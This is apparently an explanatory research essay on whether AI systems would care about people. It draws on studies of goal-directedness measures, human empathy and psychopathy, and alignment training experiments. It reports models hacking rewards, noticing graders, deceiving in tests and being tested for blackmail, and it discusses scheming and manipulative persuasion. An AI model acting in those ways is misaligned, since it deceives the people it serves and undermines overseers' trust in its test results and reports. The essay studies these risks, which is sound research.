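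Developers report related findings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic reported signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also reported that Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. A model can be aware of a grader without wanting to satisfy it, just as a student may know what an examiner likes and still write what she believes. But this awareness makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, as with the earlier agent that cared only about not getting caught.

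### Training a character to last

If pre-training can give a model good or bad characters, developers might try to strengthen the good ones before training the model to get results. OpenAI researchers tried this with a model similar to o4-mini in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly. Both copies then learned to solve mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training.

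The copy trained on stories about good AIs gave better answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations, but in more realistic conversations and tasks the difference between the copies mostly disappeared. On a test that required concern for human well-being, the copy trained on stories about bad AIs did better. The stories seem to have had only a shallow effect. As the models were trained for results, their scores in the conversation tests improved, except in a test of willingness to blackmail someone. That improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training steadily wears away good behaviour.

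Jose and Stastny found a more troubling gap between a model's stated beliefs and how it learns. Before teaching Llama to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model came to approve of reward hacking, defended this view when challenged and judged its own cheating more favourably. After it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents, even though its new view should have inoculated it well. A model can therefore profess a belief that doesn't control how further training changes it.

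Similar documents worked when they didn't have to overcome an existing association. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat then led this copy, but not the original model, to give more weight to consequences when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that pre-training had linked cheating with bad character too firmly for the other documents to break the link. *Alignment Pretraining* similarly cites evidence that models tend to revert to what they learned in pre-training. This tendency would help preserve any decent motives models took from human writing, but also their less welcome associations.

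Training models on documents about how they are meant to behave, and then on examples of good behaviour, seems to work better than training them on the examples alone. In Anthropic's experiments, it reduced misconduct more, whether there were 1,250 examples or 80,000.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's good character. They added a small number of conversations to its normal training and rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better than an equally trained comparison model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. In another experiment, rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health also improved behaviour in other areas. The persona account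 would lead us to expect this spread of good behaviour, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character also had less effect on the model with the improved character than on the comparison model. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained two models to give bad medical advice. The behaviour of the one that had first learned good traits worsened much less outside medicine than the other's. Since the other model had received no reinforcement learning, the difference may not be due to the traits. Results from prompts alone were less encouraging. Crable reports that the psychologist Roshni Lulla found it easy to make chatbots adopt sociopathic behaviour, but that strongly prosocial prompts left them fairly neutral.

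The experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning must erode good behaviour. Someone who shares Byrnes's worry could answer that the model had only learned what graders like. Researchers could test this with Højmark's method, by convincing the model that its grader now rewards dishonesty while its developers still want honesty, and seeing whether it keeps telling the truth.

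## What measures of goal-directedness show about social motives

Researchers can measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, at least in simple settings. Much of the worry about asocial AI concerns systems that are very good at pursuing goals, but whether a high score is a sign that a system cares about nobody depends on how the measures work.

### Predicting a system from its goals

The best-known formal measure builds on Dennett's permissive view of agency. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. An engineer could predict an alarm clock from its parts and the laws of physics. Most of us assume that it will ring at the time we set, because somebody designed it to. The third way, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want,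 and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

According to Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system, "whatever its innards", really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior reliably and in detail by attributing them to it.

He suggests starting with desires that need no further explanation, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. These mostly concern the agent itself, but the method works equally well with other desires. We can predict what a nurse will do by assuming she wants her patients to recover, and what a burglar will do by assuming he wants the silver. If the predictions succeed, we have a reason to attribute a goal to each of them, but only the content of the goal makes one more social than the other.

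### Turning prediction into a score

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a candidate utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For the mouse, this might be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
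2. For each level of success the mouse could have, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, find the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, and entropy is a measure of randomness.) The randomness avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it pursues it.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's behaviour, and work out how much better it predicts than a policy that gives every action the same probability.

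For a single decision, the policies in the second step make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β rises above 0, the agent takes the best action more reliably. When β is negative, it tends to take the worst action.

A prediction earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat. Suppose an agent has two actions and takes the one that serves its goal 90 per cent of the time. A policy that gives this action probability x earns, on average,

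0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln(1 − x)

The average log probability of the agent's actions is −0.693 for random choice (x = 0.5). It is −0.470 for x = 0.99, which is overconfident and heavily penalised for the one case in ten that it gets wrong. The maximum is −0.325, at x = 0.9. The agent's goal-directedness is therefore −0.325 − (−0.693), or about 0.37 nats. An agent that always took the goal-serving action would score about 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that took it 80 per cent of the time would score 0.19.

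The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, and it is zero for any goal that the agent can't affect. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that an optimal agent's score fell as they made the goal easier by enlarging the target area, because success at an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

### Scoring a cooperator

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating always raises the joint payoff by 1. If the candidate goal is joint payoff, an agent that always cooperates therefore always takes the best action, and it scores 0.69.

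The agent always takes the action that is worst for its own payoff. It still scores 0.69 when the candidate goal is its own payoff, because the measure counts any reliable connection between a goal and behaviour, including reliably doing badly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one might prefer to call such an agent negatively goal-directed, and they suggest giving the score a minus sign whenever the agent does worse than random choice. With this change, the results are as follows:

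| Candidate goal | Agent that always cooperates | Agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Joint payoff (λ = 1) | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Own payoff (λ = 0) | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Own payoff plus half the other's (λ = 1/2) | 0 | 0 |

Each agent has a goal for which it gets the highest possible score, so the cooperator is no less goal-directed than the defector. In the last row, both actions have the same value, so the goal doesn't predict which one the agent will choose. Any λ above 1/2 would give the cooperator +0.69, so we can't use this game to measure how much the cooperator cares.

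A measure of goal-directedness can detect concern for others, provided that the researcher includes it among the candidate goals and tests situations in which it makes a difference. Suppose an agent can give up 1 so that somebody else gets 4, 3, 2 or 1, with each offer equally likely. An agent that gives the other's payoff a weight of λ = 0.4 accepts the first two offers and refuses the others. The agent's own payoff scores 0 as a candidate goal, because helping always lowers that payoff by 1 and the goal therefore predicts the same chance of helping for every offer. Joint payoff scores 0.16 nats per decision, and the correct goal, with λ = 0.4, scores 0.69.

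It is harder to tell whether the agent values the other's gain for its own sake. Suppose an agent with λ = 0 cooperates with a partner who plays GRIM because there is a 0.8 chance of another round. Cooperation also gives the higher joint payoff, 20 against 11. The agent would cooperate to maximize either its own payoff or the joint payoff, so it scores 0.69 for each goal.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose a waiter can affect his tips only through how satisfied his customers are. His behaviour will then look at least as goal-directed towards some level of customer satisfaction as towards any level of tips, even if he cares only about money. The score therefore can't distinguish instrumental from terminal goal adoption as long as satisfying customers also earns him tips. To distinguish them, we would have to change the situation,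 for example by telling the waiter that tonight's customers have already paid and won't return.

### Do language models use all their abilities?

This measure is difficult to apply to a language model. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so it would tell us little to score a model on the text it writes. Everitt and colleagues instead asked how much of its ability a model uses when somebody gives it a task:

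goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, suppose random choice gives towers averaging 15 cm and a model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If the model's towers average 17 cm, it scores 2/3.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a simulated world with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful model would measure every block several times. To estimate the models' abilities, the researchers also gave them the parts of each task separately, then simulated how well the models would do on the whole task if they performed each part as well as they had separately.

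In another task, the models divided the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and built them. One action in five went wrong at random, and one update in five came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. A final task combined building with measuring.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but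 they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

The prompt set the goal in these tests, so a high score means a model worked hard at an assigned task. A devoted assistant and a system that only wanted a reward could both score 1. A low score isn't a sign of kindness either. Everitt and colleagues suggest that earlier training to keep answers short might have competed with the goal of stacking blocks precisely.

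They also point out that many ethical principles require an agent to be less than fully goal-directed, since making money is good but not by fraud. Suppose a model that acts at random makes no money, while it could make 60 honestly or 100 by fraud. If it refuses to commit fraud, it scores 0.6 on making money. A score of 1 would show that the model gave the victims too little weight to forgo the extra 40, which is evidence about its social motives. A test can provide such evidence only if the model could gain by harming somebody, which it can't do by stacking blocks.

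### Looking inside a model

Poor results can also come from false beliefs, which behaviour alone may not reveal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore tests a model's behaviour and also examines its internal activity. The model tested was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, which had to move through a grid to a goal square. It tried each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

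The model's share of optimal moves fell from about 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on its way, it succeeded every time. But it picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistakes on those grids were moves towards the key. When one of two equally good routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

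The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a system can pursue its given goal very successfully and still have other tendencies from its training data. A tendency to help people could persist in a similar way, although an attraction to keys is not itself a social motive.

The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to decode the contents of each grid square from the model's internal activity. The probes were right about 70 per cent of the time, and usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been optimal moves if the decoded map had been correct. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

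The result is less striking than it looks because, with only four possible moves, some mistakes would match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves were optimal more often on the true grid (87 per cent) than on the decoded one (82.5 per cent). Changing the model's internal activity affected its choices only when the researchers changed all its layers at once, so they have not shown that the decoded map guides its moves.

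Research on social motives needs the same distinction between mistakes and indifference. Someone who buys a friend an unwanted present may still care a great deal about the friend. This model was alone in its grid, so the study doesn't show whether it would care about anyone. A future experiment could add a second agent, trapped behind a locked door, that the first could free by making a short detour. If the first agent walked past, probes might reveal whether it had noticed that the other was trapped.

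### Does the observer decide the answer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and it takes the same path in each case. Likewise, an agent that shares its money may want the other person to do well, may want to look generous or may be following a rule.

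They also criticise the assumption that nothing in an agent's surroundings makes decisions. In their example, two mice smell the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. To decide what to do, the watching mouse has to judge whether the other is bluffing or is just bad at following a scent. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a problem for measuring social motives, which by definition involve other agents.

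Finally, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance.

The last result is the least worrying, because researchers can examine more than a model's raw weights. The grid study examined a model's activity while it worked and found roughly where the goal was, but this does not establish that the model wanted to reach it. Researchers can also avoid the problem of the two mice by fixing one agent's strategy, as in the GRIM example, but they then learn only how the other agent behaves towards that kind of partner.

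A measurement can depend on a point of view without being a matter of opinion, and this is the best reply to the general objection. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency also requires a frame of reference. The observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, which variables to use in explaining its actions, and what counts as a meaningful goal or as adapting to circumstances. Once the observer has made these choices, a score of 0.69 is not a matter of opinion.

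But some frames are surely better than others; otherwise we could say that a rock wants to roll downhill. Abel and colleagues think it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Dennett says we should choose the frame that predicts best. He holds that belief is perfectly objective, though we can detect it only by using the intentional stance and seeing how well it works. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) adds that people who see hidden intentions behind everything predict badly. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given what we know about it, rather than asking whether it is one.

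Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. For language models, an important assumption is where to draw the boundary of the agent. In the earlier example of a router that switches between characters, we will find concern for the user if we score only the characters, but if we score the whole system, we may find that the goal of prolonging the conversation predicts its behaviour better. Someone assessing the system's safety should draw the boundary around everything that affects what it does.

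### One goal or a tangle of motives

An agent that scores highly on one goal may still have other motives, and whether they can affect its behaviour depends on how it is built. Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes two possibilities. In a cleanly goal-directed system, the goal is separate from the general abilities for pursuing it, so one could replace the goal without changing the abilities. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires, and it may be impossible to distinguish the system's goals from its abilities.

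People seem to be somewhere in between. We can work out how to do a task we have never seen, but we also take a biscuit because we happened to pass the jar, and many of us are honest without calculating whether honesty will benefit us.

Carlsmith imagines two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals but enjoys the work. Bob has a good reason to do the job well, but he will probably do it worse than Fred, because the animals' suffering distracts him and he can't bring himself to be rough with them. His compassion for animals affects how he works even when it interferes with his plan to raise money for them.

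A single score can't distinguish compassion of this kind from carelessness. Suppose two agents repeatedly have a chance to gain 1, and one time in ten, taking it reduces someone else's payoff by 100. The careless agent takes 90 per cent of its chances, whether or not they hurt anyone. The scrupulous agent takes every harmless chance and no harmful ones. Both score 0.37 if the candidate goal is their own payoff. If the goal also includes others' payoffs, weighted by λ = 0.1, the scrupulous agent scores 0.69 and the careless one scores 0, because the weighted harm it does cancels its gains.

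The asocial conclusion therefore requires more than strong goal-directedness. It follows if an agent cleanly pursues a single goal that leaves other people out, since nothing else in the agent could make it consider them. But a single goal could also include other people, as the joint payoff does. Byrnes pointed out that having several goals doesn't protect anyone if all of them leave people out. A messy agent could have some concern for others outside its main goal, though Carlsmith warns that messy agents can also seek power, as people do.

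Carlsmith expects AI systems of roughly human ability, and even somewhat beyond it, to remain messy to some extent. Systems that have to handle many unfamiliar tasks will need explicit reasoning about means and ends, but rules of thumb are faster in familiar conditions. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade. Carlsmith thinks researchers may rely too heavily on the model of an agent that maximises a single utility function, and he considers this one of the most likely ways in which thinking about alignment could be badly mistaken.

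He also thinks there is some case that scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later, requires cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. A schemer must be ready to drop its good behaviour when it stops being useful, so it can't be helpful purely out of habit. If he is right, a messy system is less likely to be a schemer, but it could still fail people in situations where its good habits don't apply.

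## Whether empathy produces cooperation

An agent that habitually treats people well could be safer even if its main goal takes no account of them, and empathy seems a natural source of such habits. A common view is that understanding how others feel leads an agent to share their feelings, which makes it care about them and therefore cooperate. Any of these steps can fail, so each needs its own evidence.

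### From knowing to sharing

Some people recognise feelings that they don't share. In 2010, Alice Jones, Essi Viding and colleagues compared autistic boys with boys who had psychopathic tendencies, which include shallow emotions, manipulation, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. All the boys were aged 9 to 16. Those with psychopathic tendencies had no trouble working out what somebody else was thinking, but they reported weaker emotional responses to other people and cared less about hurting them. The autistic boys found it harder to take another person's perspective but cared about people's distress as much as other boys did.

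Brain scans of adults fit this pattern. Neuroscience News' *A Neurological Basis for the Lack of Empathy in Psychopaths* describes an experiment in which Jean Decety and colleagues showed prisoners pictures of bodily injuries and had them imagine each injury happening either to themselves or to somebody else. In prisoners who scored high for psychopathy, brain areas involved in empathy and concern responded normally to their own imagined pain but not to another person's. This activity is only indirect evidence of feeling, because the same areas respond to many other things.

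People with psychopathy may fail to empathize more out of habit than inability. In 2013, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues showed offenders with psychopathy short films of hands touching each other, sometimes painfully. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, most of the difference disappeared.

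Lindsey Drayton and colleagues found something similar for perspective-taking in a 2018 study of 106 men in a high-security prison. Each man saw a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a figure who could see only some of them. Most people take longer to say how many dots they themselves see when the figure sees a different number, which suggests that they take its point of view automatically. The higher a prisoner's psychopathy score, the smaller this delay was. The men could still say what the figure saw when asked.

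When most people know what someone feels, they seem to share the feeling without deciding to, while people with psychopathy can share it when asked. This is a rough human parallel to Yudkowsky's claim that a machine could predict people without any fellow feeling.

### From sharing to concern

For more than 35 years, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues have studied concern, which In-Mind's *Altruism* describes as "feeling for, not feeling as, the other".

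In a 1981 experiment, Batson's team tested whether people help out of concern or to escape their own distress. They had 44 women watch another student, Elaine, apparently receive a series of electric shocks. Each woman could offer to take Elaine's place. Half could leave after two of the shocks if they didn't help, while the others would have to watch them all. The researchers also made Elaine's values and interests look either similar to the woman's own, which tends to increase concern, or different. The table shows the share who offered to take her place.

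| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seems different** | 18% | 64% |
| **Elaine seems similar** | 91% | 82% |

Women who thought Elaine was unlike them mostly helped only when they would otherwise have to watch her, as we would expect if personal distress motivated them. Those who thought she was like them usually helped either way. When the women didn't have to watch, 18 per cent of the first group helped, compared with 91 per cent of the second. Each figure comes from just 11 women, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

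In 1997, Batson's team asked students to listen to a young woman in trouble and imagine either how she felt or how they would feel in her place. Both groups felt concern, but those who imagined themselves in her place also felt distress. A person who shares another's feeling can therefore be concerned for them and also have a reason to turn away.

Psychopathy offers some evidence that sharing others' feelings produces concern for them, because people who share those feelings less also tend to care less about other people. But a single underlying cause could reduce both.

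### From concern to cooperation

According to Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he reports that laboratory experiments have given the hypothesis "quite strong support". If it is right, empathic concern should raise cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

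Batson and Moran (1999) tested whether empathy increases cooperation in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*. Each of 60 undergraduate women played the game once. Some were led to feel empathy for the other player, and the game was described to some as a social exchange and to others as a business transaction. Empathy significantly increased cooperation under both descriptions. Among the women not led to feel empathy, the business description reduced cooperation. Batson and Moran concluded that people don't apply their moral principles to business but still act there on their concern for a particular person.

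Concern could have raised cooperation in that experiment without making anyone willing to accept a loss, because a woman who felt warmly towards the other player might have expected her to cooperate and wanted to return the favour. Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, ruled this out by telling another 60 women, before they chose, that the other player had already defected. Of the women led to feel empathy, 45 per cent still cooperated, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

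With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating with a known defector still requires a λ above 1/2, so the result is good evidence that induced empathy can make some people accept a loss for a stranger's benefit. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, and more than half of the women led to feel empathy still defected.

Concern for one person can also harm others. In 1995, Batson and colleagues told 60 students about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. The students could move her up the waiting list, past children who had a stronger claim. Among students who had tried to stay objective while listening to an interview with her, 33 per cent moved her up, compared with 73 per cent of those who had imagined how she felt.

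The same thing can happen in a social dilemma. Suppose four people each have a token. Someone who keeps their token gets 1. If they put it in a common pool, it doubles in value and each of the four gets 0.5. They can also give it to Ann, who then gets 1.

An agent that weights everyone else's payoff by 0.4 values putting its token in the pool at 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 it gets from keeping the token, so it contributes. If an agent instead weights Ann's payoff by 1.5 and ignores the other two players, contributing is worth 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 to it, but giving Ann the token is worth 1.5. It gives her the token, and the group gets 1 in total instead of 2. If this agent also weighted the other two players' payoffs by 0.4 each, contributing would be worth 1.65 to it, so it would contribute.

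In *Empathy-induced altruism*, Batson and Ahmad (2009) argue that favouring people one feels empathy for can threaten the common good more than selfishness does, partly because people disapprove of selfishness more than of favouritism. In a 1999 experiment by Batson's team, selfish participants contributed more to the group when others would learn of their choice, but participants who felt empathy for one member still favoured that member.

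However, favouring one person needn't mean giving less to the group. Researchers in Spain ran three similar experiments in which people gave more to the person they felt for but no less to the common pool. The researchers suggest that becoming aware of one individual may also make people notice the others.

### Psychopathy in a repeated game

If concern makes people cooperate, people who lack it should cooperate less. *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy* (Rilling, Glenn and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 30 people from Emory University in Atlanta. None had a diagnosis of psychopathy, but two questionnaires measured how strongly each had its traits. While in a brain scanner, each person played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of two partners they had met, but a computer made the partners' choices. It played a forgiving version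 of tit for tat, answering a defection with a defection only 67 per cent of the time.

Overall, psychopathy did not correlate significantly with cooperation. Among the 15 men, those who scored higher on one of the questionnaires cooperated less (a correlation of −0.58) and were more likely to break off mutual cooperation (−0.64). Among the women, neither correlation was significant. The other questionnaire showed no such relationship in either sex. Rilling and colleagues looked at many correlations in a small sample and advise caution about the difference between men and women.

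Even the result for men doesn't show how a selfish player would behave. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperating partner. The partner then retaliates with probability 0.67, and if it does, a player who has gone back to cooperating loses 2, so the expected loss is 1.34. A patient, selfish agent (λ = 0) that knew its partner's strategy would therefore cooperate for 19 rounds and defect only in the last, so it would look like one of the most cooperative people in the experiment.

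The men who kept defecting were therefore doing badly even by a selfish standard. Rilling and colleagues describe them as taking an immediate gain that hurt them in the long term, and connect this to the weak impulse control that psychopaths report. Their figures only partly support that connection. In men, cooperation correlated negatively with both sides of psychopathy, but more strongly with the callous and manipulative side (−0.60) than with the impulsive side (−0.30), although a sample of 15 men is too small to put much weight on the difference.

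In the scans, people with high scores showed relatively more activity in an area linked to deliberate control, and less in one linked to emotion, when they cooperated. Rilling and colleagues think these people may have reasoned their way to cooperation, whereas low scorers found it rewarding in itself. They acknowledge that the high scorers' reasoning could have been moral as well as selfish.

Defecting can serve an agent's long-term interests, depending on its partner. In 2008, Andreas Mokros and colleagues reported that offenders with psychopathy cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma than healthy volunteers and earned more by doing so.

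### Is "sociopath" the right word?

Omohundro and Byrnes both compare a capable asocial machine to a sociopath, a word people often use interchangeably with "psychopath". The comparison is partly apt, because people with psychopathy show that an agent can understand others while caring little about them.

Psychopathy is a misleading guide to how an agent without empathy would behave, because people with psychopathy also learn poorly from punishment. James Blair and colleagues showed this in 2004. Their participants saw numbers on a screen and could press a key in response to each. Pressing for some numbers earned points and pressing for others lost them, in amounts from 1 to 2,000. People with psychopathy learned to press for the rewarding numbers as well as the other participants did. But they kept pressing for the losing ones more often, and larger losses didn't reduce their mistakes.

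A competent planner would not have this weakness. If it lost 2,000 points for an action, it would stop doing it or find a way to do it without the penalty. So as long as it expected to be caught, penalties would control it better than they control many human criminals. It might never show the warning signs that expose human psychopaths, such as reckless lies and broken promises over small stakes.

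People with psychopathy also have social motives that an asocial agent lacks. Clinical descriptions mention a sense of superiority, a desire for control and sometimes cruelty. An agent that wants only paperclips doesn't need admiration and gets no pleasure from domination, so anyone who expects it to act like a villain may fail to recognise it. "Patient and indifferent" would describe it better than "sociopathic".

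### An artificial agent with adjustable concern

Researchers have tried several ways of building something like empathy into machines. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a robot that shares a person's objective but has to infer what that objective is. A year later, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed that machines should value keeping other agents' options open. In 2024, Tadayuki Matsumura and colleagues simulated robots that took estimates of each other's internal states into account when choosing how to move.

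In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (February 2026, revised August 2026), Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues separate understanding a partner from caring about that partner. Their model uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions it expects to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce its uncertainty.

The agents play 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each assumes that its partner's mind is built like its own but with unknown settings, such as how readily the partner cooperates, how much it reciprocates and how much it cares. It updates its estimates after every round and uses them to predict the partner's next move. It then scores each action by

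(1 − w) × own expected result + w × partner's expected result

and adds a bonus for learning about the partner. The researchers fix w in advance, between 0 and 1. Apart from the bonus, the agent ranks actions as if λ were w/(1 − w), so w = 0.5 is the same as λ = 1.

The main experiment compared three kinds of agent over 25 runs. Two selfish agents never both cooperated, whether or not they had the learned model of their partner. Two agents with the model and w = 0.6 (λ = 1.5) both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

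Albarracin and colleagues conclude that predicting a partner doesn't produce cooperation unless the agent also values the partner's welfare. This is true in their game, but the design nearly guarantees this result. The agents planned only one round ahead, so better prediction could not have given a selfish agent a reason to cooperate.

Prediction has more effect when agents plan further ahead. In another test, an agent with λ of about 0.43 played against tit for tat. It cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when it planned one round ahead and in 95 per cent when it planned two, because it could then predict that cooperating now would bring cooperation later. Planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation when the partner was another agent like itself, which responded only weakly to its moves.

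One of the two main reasons cooperation between caring agents can fail is that they don't care enough. Two agents with λ = 0.43 both cooperated in about 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 83 per cent for two agents with λ = 1. Around the threshold, agents switched frequently between cooperation and defection.

We can estimate the threshold from the payoffs. If the partner cooperates, an agent that defects gains 2 and its partner loses 3, so cooperating requires λ > 2/3. If the partner defects, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 4, so cooperating requires only λ > 1/4. The February version put the threshold at λ = 1/4 for agents that choose without error, and the August revision put it at about 0.72. These figures differ mostly because of what the agents expect of each other, so neither is a general measure of how much concern cooperation needs.

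Cooperation also fails if only one agent cares. An agent with λ = 1.5 kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, and got 0 in every round while the partner got 5. It predicted the defections almost perfectly, but still cooperated because cooperating was worth 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 under its own objective and defecting only 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting an agent's concern depend on how much its partner seems to care, but they haven't built this. It would protect the agent from open exploitation, but would also give partners a reason to fake concern.

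### Training a language model to treat others like itself

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) is inspired by the brain. When most people see someone in pain, their brains respond partly as they would to their own pain. This overlap is weaker in people with psychopathic traits, who are also more likely to deceive. The researchers therefore tried to increase a similar overlap between self and other in language models.

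Researchers give a model two nearly identical prompts, one about itself and one about somebody else, and measure how much its internal activity differs between them. They then adjust the model to reduce this difference. The reasoning is that to lie, a model has to treat a claim as false while presenting it as true to somebody else, which should be harder if it represents the other person as it represents itself.

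In the main test, a would-be burglar asks which of two rooms contains something valuable, and the model counts as deceptive if it sends him to the wrong one. The original abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that deceptive answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, fell from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent, with no observed loss of general ability. AE Studio, the company behind the research, later reported a fall from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent for the same model. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, the rate fell from 100 to 9.3 per cent. The method also made simple game-playing agents more honest with each other about where to find items.

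In a follow-up, the team tried to get the same effect with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, without directly comparing internal activity. They reported that this also reduced deception, which would make the method easier to use.

These reductions are large, but this is a strange test of empathy. A person who cared about the owner of the house would lie to the burglar. A model that tells the burglar the truth may be more honest, but that doesn't show that it gives more weight to anyone's welfare. To test for concern, researchers could offer the model a reward for a choice that harms somebody and measure how large the reward has to be before the model makes that choice.

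The method is also meant to make an agent feel as the other does, which Batson distinguishes from feeling for them. Treating someone as oneself works well when both want the same thing, but otherwise the agent needs to take the difference into account. For example, someone who loves surprise parties may be wrong to give one to a friend who hates them.

### Better understanding and better manipulation

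An agent that models people accurately can also use what it learns to manipulate them. Albarracin and colleagues accept this, and cite research on people who understand others well and use the knowledge against them. They reply that an agent will use its knowledge to help if its objective gives positive weight to the other person's state, and for its own ends if it gives that state no weight.

They believe their experiments demonstrate the danger, because selfish agents with a good model of their partner exploited caring ones. But selfish agents without the learned model gained just as much, 4.99 more per round than their partner, since exploiting someone who always cooperates doesn't require understanding them.

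Insight becomes dangerous when an agent can choose how to persuade. Suppose it can spend 1 on trying to sell a person something useless, and a sale would earn it 5 and lose the person 8. If it knows nothing about the person, its chance of success is 10 per cent, so it expects to lose 0.5 and doesn't try. If it knows what the person is afraid of, its chance is 60 per cent and it expects to gain 2. The objection is therefore right about an agent with λ = 0. The case of λ = 0.5 supports the reply. The agent then counts half of the person's loss as its own, so even a successful sale is worth only 5 − 4 = 1 to it. That is no more than the attempt costs, so it leaves the person alone however well it understands them.

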